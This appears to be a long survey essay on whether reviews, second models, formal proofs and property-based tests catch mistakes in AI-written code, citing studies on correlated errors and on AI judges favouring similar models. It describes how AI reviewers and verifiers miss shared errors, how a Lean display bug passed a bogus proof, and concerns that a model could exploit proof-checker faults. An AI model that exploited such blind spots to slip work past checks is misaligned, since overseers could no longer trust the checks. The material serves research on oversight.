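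The method gives no protection against faults in the original function. If the function computed the wrong circle, every accepted variant would compute the same wrong circle. Different source code may also become identical after compilation. Of the 170 equivalent variants, only 93 were still distinct after the compiler applied its strongest standard optimisations. Running two versions took about twice as long as running one. The experiment covered only functions that call no others and have no effect beyond returning a result.

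## Does a second AI reviewer see what the first one missed?

Tests and reference programs need a source of expected answers, but a reviewer needs only the code and a description of what it should do. Review is therefore possible even when no older program exists. AI models now do much of this code review.

### How much one review misses

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests. Based on stronger tests and their own recheck, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models saw the original problem report and could run the code and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

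At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong changes, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, they accepted 65% to 78%. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong changes and 91% of the correct ones, so an approval multiplied the odds that a change was wrong by about 0.64. About one in six of the Django changes that pass the benchmark fail the stronger tests. At that rate, an approval lowers the chance that a change is wrong from 17% to 11%.

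These results may understate how well the reviewers did, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may check something the problem report never asked for. Without those 32, the advantage of high effort was no longer statistically clear. Shen and colleagues also found that Opus tended to accept wrong changes when it could recall the Django developers' own fix from its training, perhaps because it judged the changes against that memory.

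Models often fail to notice defects that they could easily repair. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real changes that developers had accepted and later had to correct. In one, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest made it recognise virtual environments (separate installations of Python) by a standard marker file. The popular tool conda didn't create that file, and the problem surfaced 23 days later. The researchers gave the original tasks to eleven models, which on average completed 60.7% of them, but only 14.8% without the defect that people had later found. When the researchers described the defects, the models fixed 91.2% of them. Widely used sets of code-review instructions did not help. Every defect in the collection had escaped its human author, so people find these problems easy to miss too.

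Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious can produce false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts may lead models to report errors in correct code.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest studies of how far AI models' mistakes coincide use exam questions instead of code, because their answers are easy to compare.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the public leaderboard HELM. Each question had one right option and three wrong ones. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They would have done so a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7%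 expected by chance.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two models with nothing in common will still choose the same option 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for difficult inputs. The 60% figure therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same material. But a checker that chooses the same wrong option will miss the error, whatever the reason.

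Models from the same company agreed more often, though only by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both miss if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and to about 52% if each is one standard deviation less accurate.

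They then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and graded the other models against its answers. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, another model is right on 70, and both are right on 65. The judge rejects five of the other model's right answers. Both models are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those, the judge also accepts five wrong answers, and the other model's grade is 70, which is correct. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge accepts nine wrong answers, and the grade is 74.

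The real judges erred in this way. Each overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones, sometimes marking their right answers wrong. These judges only compared answers, as a check against a reference implementation does. But a reviewer who reads someone else's reasoning might recognise a mistake they would have made themselves.

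### Judges favour models that err as they do

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had judges read written answers without an answer key. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are that doesn't rise merely because both are accurate. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (*c*<sub>observed</sub> − *c*<sub>expected</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>expected</sub>),

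where *c*<sub>observed</sub> is how often the two models give the same answer and *c*<sub>expected</sub> is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions are both right on 81% and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so *c*<sub>expected</sub> is 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that is torn between two options counts as partly agreeing with either.

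Nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The preference also extended to similar models from other companies, so excluding models from the judge's own family does not remove it. Because the study is correlational, it cannot establish that similarity causes the leniency.

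*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to have a model judge answers and keep only those it accepts. The paper defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers a judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. In tests on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the gain was largest when the judge came from a different family of models and smallest when a model judged its own answers. The strongest families gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

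One likely reason is that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Most errors left in the strong models' answers are ones this checking missed.

There is less evidence of self-preference on code. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 was more likely to judge its own programs correct than programs written by another model, QwQ-32B.

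### Reviewing its own code in a fresh session

A model can miss its own error because it never rechecks its output, or because it rechecks and makes the same mistake again. A review in a fresh session can help only in the first case.

Models often fail to reconsider their own answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own answer or in text from someone else, and most models corrected the errors much more often in the other text. The follow-up paper, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), gives an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for fourteen open models and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3%. These models evidently had the knowledge needed to find the errors. However, the main tests used mathematics problems with planted errors, and a model is more likely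 to detect a planted error than its own misunderstanding.

*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) studied real mistakes that eleven models made when converting short programs from Python 2, an old version of the language, to Python 3. Dividing the whole number 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. On 20 programs with traps of this kind, the models silently changed the results in 262 of 660 attempts. Each model then judged its own conversions in a separate session, without being told who had written them. Together, they approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions, or 31.7%.

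The models behind this average differed sharply. Six approved none of their faulty conversions, and the other five approved between 21% and all of them. The model that approved all of its faulty conversions explained in one case that division works differently in the two versions, but still concluded that leaving the division sign unchanged would preserve the program's behaviour. Another model changed the results in 65% of its attempts but rejected all of those conversions on review. A model can therefore make a mistake when writing code and still recognise it on review. Rejecting every faulty conversion would be weaker evidence of this, though, if the model also rejected most correct ones.

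Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews done in a fresh session with reviews done in the session that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its reports that match a planted error. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could be chance. Reviewing a second time in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%.

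A fresh session seems to help less with reviews than with tests, because a reviewer has to look at the code. A tester can work from the description alone, the condition in which Konstantinou and colleagues found the benefit.

### A reviewer from another developer

Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, whoever wrote the work.

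Even the mixed pair's misses were correlated. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65 of the same errors. On the code alone, Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than any reviewer from another developer, mainly because more of its reports matched planted errors.

The experiment is limited as evidence about honest mistakes because Claude had planted the errors deliberately, so a fresh Claude session had no particular reason to believe them. The scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because it compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

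In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 recent programming-contest problems and then review both sets. Any mistakes in the programs were therefore the models' own. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return a final program, either the draft or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
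|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |

Each model reviewed both sets of drafts in the table, which helps to separate reviewing skill from blind spots. Claude repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's failing drafts, while GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of them. The two did equally well on Claude's failing drafts. If Claude is the better reviewer in general, a blind spot for its own mistakes would explain why it did no better than GPT-5.5 on those drafts. But Claude had only ten failing drafts, so one more repair by either reviewer would noticeably change the comparison.

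GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failing drafts without running them, so many of those mistakes did not come from misunderstandings that it was bound to repeat. At least one failure was only a formatting problem that stopped the grader from reading the program. The reviewers may also have solved some problems from scratch instead of finding the fault in the draft. Claude's reviews brought GPT-5.5's drafts to 89.7%, slightly below the 91.4% Claude scored when it wrote the programs itself.

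A weaker reviewer can do harm if it is allowed to rewrite the code. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, in one case by replacing a sound method with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change.

Records of ordinary development aren't enough to determine how often a reviewer misses the same defects as the author. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records name the product that wrote or reviewed a change but rarely the model behind it, and that nobody has a complete list of the defects in each change.

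### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues also found. But in the contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues examined, stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models.

The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, even if their wrong outputs differed. Two strong models might rarely fail together but give the same wrong answer whenever they do. CAPA counts all agreement beyond chance, on both right and wrong answers.

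The two studies also paired models differently. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with others of similar accuracy, whereas the contest study mostly compared them with weaker ones. The contest study's overlap score cannot be high when one program fails far more tests than the other. Suppose one program fails one of 20 tests and another fails ten, including that one. The overlap is as large as possible, but the score is only 1.0, compared with 4.4 for two programs that fail the same ten tests. Stronger models would therefore look more distinct even if weaker models' programs failed every test that theirs did.

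The score can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the lowest overlap, also gained the most from voting. The type of task probably matters too, since an exam question offers only a few wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. When a coding task has one tempting mistake, capable models can share it, just as 18 of the 48 launch interceptor programs made the same mistake about a circle. Python's division rule was a similar trap. The models in the study by Reddy and colleagues tended to fail on the same programs, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models.

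Grading essays and other work against a rubric falls between exam questions and code, since there is no fixed list of wrong answers but the judge still chooses from a few levels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in rubric grading even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Using each vendor's stronger model did not remove the correlation.

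## Do machine-checked proofs escape shared mistakes?

An AI reviewer may approve a wrong program because it makes the same mistake as the author. Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgement with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and a small conventional program checks the proof.

The specification has to be in a formal language, where every statement has exactly one meaning. For the leap-year function, it could require the answer "leap year" exactly when the year is divisible by 4 and either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. Unlike a test of 1900 alone, a proof covers every year. If the function lacks the century rule, there is no valid proof that it meets the specification, because 1900 is a counterexample.

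### Why an invalid proof seldom passes

In a proof system such as Lean or Rocq, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The core of the system, called the kernel, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs suits language models well, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

A model that leaves out the century rule for leap years may produce an invalid argument that its function is correct, and a reviewer with the same misconception might accept it. The kernel can't make that mistake because it contains rules of logic and nothing about calendars. An invalid proof passes only if it triggers a fault in the checker, and a mistake about leap years doesn't make that more likely.

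The software around the kernel is larger and can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) reports that people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider whether a model could have exploited a kernel fault, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate these proofs.

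### A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies

The kernel checks the proof against the specification it is given. Suppose the model that left out the century rule also writes the formal specification, and states that a year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 4. The model's function meets this specification for every year, so a valid proof exists and the kernel accepts it. The proof covers every year, including the century years that a set of tests might miss, but it doesn't show that the rule is correct.

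A specification can also be true of the right program and still be too weak. Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Adding requirements rules out some wrong programs but not others:

| What the specification requires | A wrong program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
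|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order and the same set of values as the input | Drops duplicates | 1, 3 |
| Ascending order, the same length and the same set of values | Drops duplicates, then repeats the smallest value to restore the length | 1, 1, 3 |
| Ascending order, with each value as often as in the input | None | |

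A model asked for a sorting function won't write one that returns an empty list, but it could easily write one that drops duplicates, for instance by storing the numbers in a data structure that keeps one copy of each. If the model's code doesn't account for duplicates, its specification may also ignore them and require only that the sorted list contain the same set of values as the input. The proof then succeeds even though the function loses data.

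Formal specifications help more when the mistake is in the method. Many of the AI-written launch interceptor programs computed the wrong circle around three points. A specification can state, without computing a circle, that the points fit if some position in the plane is within the permitted radius of all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) and a radius of 10, the position (5, 0) works. The faulty programs report that these points don't fit, so nobody could prove that they meet this specification. *CLEVER* (2025), a set of 161 verified-programming tasks in Lean, deliberately uses specifications of this kind, which Lean cannot evaluate by computation alone. But a model could still write the formula for the wrong circle into the specification.

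### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

The author of the code doesn't have to invent the specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, took their specifications from existing tests. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which runs fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes.

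The project turned fuzz tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the conversion from fuzz tests was automatic and that the proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

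Because the tests already existed, Claude's ideas about what each library should do had little chance to influence the specifications. But the property being proved is weak. Unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the answer, a leap-year function without the century rule and a sorting function that returns an empty list would both satisfy the specification, because neither crashes.

The proofs still exposed many errors that testing had missed. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had not exposed, including logic errors and memory faults such as CVE-2026-56132 in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof has to cover every input in range, so an attempt fails if the code mishandles even a rare case that random inputs might not reach in years.

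Where Claude repaired a library, the proof covers the repaired version. It doesn't show that the repair kept the library's other behaviour, since a library that rejected every file would also never crash. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets it could not prove and trusted components that were previously private. It has invited others to check the work.

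A library whose proof stops at 64 megabytes could still contain a 32-bit byte counter that overflows after about 4 gigabytes. The proofs also assume a fixed amount of memory and a single-threaded program, so they don't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

For a few programs, the project proved more than that they don't crash. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the zlib format. A public standard protects much better against shared mistakes than a specification Claude writes from its own understanding, although someone still has to translate the standard into formal language correctly.

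### What a proof assumes about the machine

A proof about a program also needs a formal description of how the program runs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that when an AI model translates ordinary code into Lean, the result is the model's interpretation of that code. It may leave out an error path, and the proof then will not cover errors on that path. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but the published measurements they cite support the warning.

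In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a system in which several computers keep a shared record. Etcd uses a method called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across the benchmark, descriptions by leading models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real system.

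Such descriptions can still help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Claude Opus 5.5 formalised the code of one of Anthropic's developer tools, which led to 16 pull requests with fixes. Developers can confirm that a bug found this way is real by checking the original program, but they have no equivalent way to confirm a successful proof.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided the translation problem by working on compiled programs. The proof relies on a description of the processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler or describe the programming language. The same processor description also works for programs written in many languages. But a proof about one compiled program doesn't automatically cover another. Anthropic's proofs concern programs for RISC-V processors, while most laptops and servers use x86 or ARM. If a compiler mistranslated the same library for x86, the RISC-V proof would still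 hold. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux and notes that x86 is harder to describe than RISC-V.

Google DeepMind used the same approach on Signal, a messaging app, in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance and other agents produced 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checked. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description whose accuracy the kernel can't check, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the proofs. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program was a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

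Compilers provide good evidence on how proved and unproved parts compare. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, as one of the first major successes of software verification. When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with their random C programs, the mistranslations they found came from parts that the proof did not cover. After those parts were repaired, about six years of processor time spent on testing exposed no more. Yang and colleagues also found that CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that don't fit the processor's format.

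For GPU kernels, the main difficulty is rounding. A specification that requires the exact average would rule out the faulty averaging kernel, which leaves out the last of 1,000 numbers, but it would also rule out a correct kernel, because that kernel rounds. A usable specification therefore has to permit some error. If it permits errors of up to 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 1, the faulty kernel meets it, just as it passed the random tests.

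### How often are AI-written specifications wrong?

In 2025, AI models were better at writing programs than at specifying them. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, each described in English. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, but its specifications were right only 52.3% of the time. The other specifications accepted wrong outputs, rejected correct ones or got the permitted inputs wrong. o3 completed 4.9% of the proofs.

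AI models have since improved at writing proofs much faster than people have checked specifications. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which measures how often models produce code with a valid proof, GPT-5 completed 38% of 4,006 Lean tasks from the FVAPPS collection. AI models wrote the FVAPPS specifications, and Ye and colleagues point out that no human validated them. Some of the proofs may therefore establish the wrong property.

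CLEVER was meant to prevent a model from making the same mistake in its code and its specification. The model reads an English description, writes a formal specification, and must prove that this specification is equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. It must also prove that its code satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, the best models completed the whole process for one of the 161 tasks.

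*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that much of the difficulty came from the references. The researchers ran three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the CLEVER benchmark and concluded that 80 of its 161 human-written references were faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

Most of the faulty references contained mistakes in using Lean. In 15 of them, the author wrote "the input is valid *and* the output is correct" instead of "*if* the input is valid, the output is correct". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid, because a program doesn't control its input. In 21 others, the author misinterpreted the English description.

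Claude often completed a proof even when the specification was faulty. It proved its code correct against the reference specification in 104 tasks, but in 34 of these the specification or one of its supporting definitions was faulty. About a third of the successful proofs were therefore weak evidence that the program matched its description. Trying to prove the code exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications.

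The agents' own specifications did better. On the 80 tasks with sound references, the run with the most detailed single-specification instructions gave these results:

| Agent | Specifications that the agent judged valid | Specifications proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 of 80 | 55 of 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57 of 80 | 41 of 80 |

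The second column is too strict, because an English description can have more than one reasonable meaning. If it leaves out what should happen for an empty list, for example, the model and the reference's author can make different choices. The first column may be too generous. A fresh session of the same agent judged whether each specification was valid, so it could miss a misunderstanding that it shared with the writer. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results and found its reasoning reliable. Claude's real success rate on these tasks is probably between 70% and 95%.

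These were short, self-contained functions, and other measurements are less encouraging. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. They also describe a model that had to formalise the deliberately wrong claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition can never hold, and this made the false claim provable.

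### Testing a specification

A developer can test a specification by checking whether it accepts a proposed output for a given input. Ye and colleagues use both correct and deliberately wrong outputs. One of their tasks is to remove the element at a given position from a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the program should remove the 3, the specification must accept 1, 2, 4, 5. It must reject 1, 2, 4, which is too short, and 2, 2, 4, 5, which changes an earlier element. For the sorting function, one test with an empty list as the wrong output would have exposed the weakest specification.

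Tests of a specification need an oracle, a way to judge whether each result is correct. If the oracle shares the specification's mistake, the tests won't expose it. Littlewood and Wright's calculations about combining tests with a proof include this possibility.

Automatic tests also miss many faults. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs and flagged 18 of the 161 tasks, whereas the agents later identified 80 faulty references. The agents had compared each reference with a separately written specification, so they could investigate any difference in meaning. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi judged the reference faulty in 77 of the 81 tasks where Claude had found a fault in it or a supporting definition.

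The comparison worked partly because people and models made different mistakes. People mostly made slips in Lean, while Claude's faulty specifications usually left out a requirement, as the weak sorting specifications do. Only five of the 81 tasks had an AI-written specification provably equivalent to the reference. In those cases, the two specifications contained the same fault, relied on the same faulty definition, or were both impossible to meet.

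Impossible specifications can pass because CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. If no program can meet either, they count as equivalent however much they differ. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program that provably meets each specification. This would rule out impossible specifications, but not the one that an empty list satisfies.

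When a program already exists, developers can compare it with the formal description on many inputs. The Anthropic project included an interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof could not show that the description was accurate, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs in both interpreters, according to OpenNET. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the 850 or so differences were known edge cases.

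## What would make a check independent of the code?

Comparing specifications exposed many faults in CLEVER because people and AI models tended to make different mistakes. Separate authorship does not guarantee different mistakes. The 48 AI-written launch interceptor programs came from separate sessions and many different models, yet 18 computed the same wrong circle. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore treats independence as a property of a pair, such as one model's code and another model's tests, so the same tests can be independent of one author's code but strongly dependent on another's.

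### Six ways to separate a check from the code

A developer can separate a check from the code in several ways, and each keeps out different mistakes. The table assumes that whoever writes the check doesn't see the code.

| Separation | Answers copied from the code | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes common to many models | Mistakes in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh session | Removed | Remain | Remain | Remain |
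| Another model | Removed | Mostly removed | Remain | Remain |
| A human author | Removed | Mostly removed | Partly removed | Mostly remain |
| A second, separately written specification | Removed | Remain | Remain | Partly removed |
| Another kind of check | Removed | Removed for some faults | Removed for some faults | Remain |
| Data from real use | Removed | Exposed if they cause visible failures | Exposed if they cause visible failures | Exposed if they cause visible failures |

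A fresh session costs almost nothing, and in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues it raised detection from 14% to 25%. But the model then can't aim its tests at weak points in the code. A developer could get both benefits by having one session read the code and propose inputs while another works out the expected answers from the description alone.

Using a different model to check the code removes fewer shared mistakes than one might expect. When Nogueira and colleagues mixed models, they got less than half of the gain they would have expected if the models failed independently. Ghanem points out that two models may have learned from the same public code or from the output of the same third model, or may run in the same harness with the same instructions. Choosing a different vendor changes only some of these factors. It also means sending the code to a second company and dealing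 with a second reviewer's false alarms.

Human testers don't share a model's training, but they can still forget the same case as the model in a geometry problem. They also lose some independence if they read the model's answer before forming their own. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A human tester should therefore write down the expected answers before seeing the model's. This takes far longer than asking a model, so most teams can do it only for a small part of their code.

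A second specification can expose an omission in the first, but keeping the two independent is difficult. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes Boeing's experience with its 7J7 aircraft project, where separate software teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence irreparably compromised. Two people who write specifications after consulting the same customer may also both leave out whatever the customer forgot to mention. When their specifications differ, someone has to decide which is right.

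Proof checkers and tools that detect memory errors apply fixed rules, so they don't depend on a model's interpretation of the task. But they prevent shared mistakes only for the kinds of fault they cover, and each one takes time to set up.

Real use is the only separation in the table that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of the task, but it tests the code only in situations that occur. A leap-year function without the century rule would work correctly every year from 1901 to 2099. Ashmore and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei in 2020. The crew stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another known event of this type.

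Any failure that a developer discovers this way also harms users. For ordinary software, a developer can limit that harm by releasing a change to a few users first, or by running the new version on recorded requests without acting on its results.

### Checks that need no expected answer

Many shared mistakes enter a check through its expected answers. In property-based testing, the tester states a property that must hold for every valid input, so there is no need to work out an answer for each one. A program called a generator produces the inputs. If the property fails, the testing library usually reduces the failing input to a simple counterexample.

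For the leap-year function, one property to test is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. A function without the century rule produces 100 and fails the test, but a tester who has forgotten the rule would also expect 100. Another property is that two years that are 400 years apart always get the same answer. This is true of the calendar, but the faulty function satisfies it too. The tester still needs a correct property that the faulty function violates.

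A metamorphic test checks whether the results of two or more runs relate to each other as they should. For example, if every price in a shopping basket doubles, the total before delivery charges should double too. Such tests are useful when nobody knows the right answer for any particular input, as in many scientific calculations.

Matrix multiplication shows how much the choice of relation matters. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, a program takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies the numbers in matching positions, and adds the results. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

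Suppose one faulty function reads the rows of B instead of its columns, and returns (17, 23), (39, 53). Another leaves out the last term of every sum, like the averaging kernel that skipped its last number, and returns (5, 6), (15, 18). A tester could try these relations:

| Relation | Rows read instead of columns | Last term left out |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling A doubles the product | Missed | Missed |
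| Multiplying A by the identity matrix gives A | Missed | Exposed |
| Swapping rows and columns in AB gives the product of B and A in reverse order, each with rows and columns swapped | Exposed | Missed |
| (AB)C equals A(BC), using the tested function for every product | Exposed | Missed |
| (AB)x equals A(Bx) for a list of numbers x, using separate code for every product with x | Exposed | Exposed |

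The fourth relation doesn't detect the omitted term because the faulty function calculates both sides and drops the same terms from each. The fifth uses separate code, so it avoids this problem unless that code contains the same omission. If x is (1, 1), then Bx is (11, 15) and A(Bx) is (41, 93). Multiplying the correct AB by x also gives (41, 93), while the two faulty products give (40, 92) and (11, 33).

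The last check, which Rusins Freivalds proposed in the 1970s, is also fast. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, it takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion to multiply the matrices in the usual way. If x consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong product passes at most half the time. This is because each wrong entry in the product is multiplied by one number in x, and once the other numbers in x are fixed, at most one of the two choices for that number can make the errors in the row cancel. Repeating the check with 20 random choices of x lets a wrong product pass less than one time in a million.

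That guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Programs that round need a tolerance, which can hide small errors. The guarantee also assumes that the tester asked for the right product. If the specification called for BA and both the programmer and the tester read it as AB, every relation in the table would still hold.

### What AI-written properties have found

AI models can write property-based tests for real software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent read the code and documentation of Python packages, wrote properties and investigated any failures. Of the bug reports the researchers reviewed, 56% described real bugs, and 86% of the 21 top-ranked reports did. They sent five reports to maintainers, who merged three of the agent's patches.

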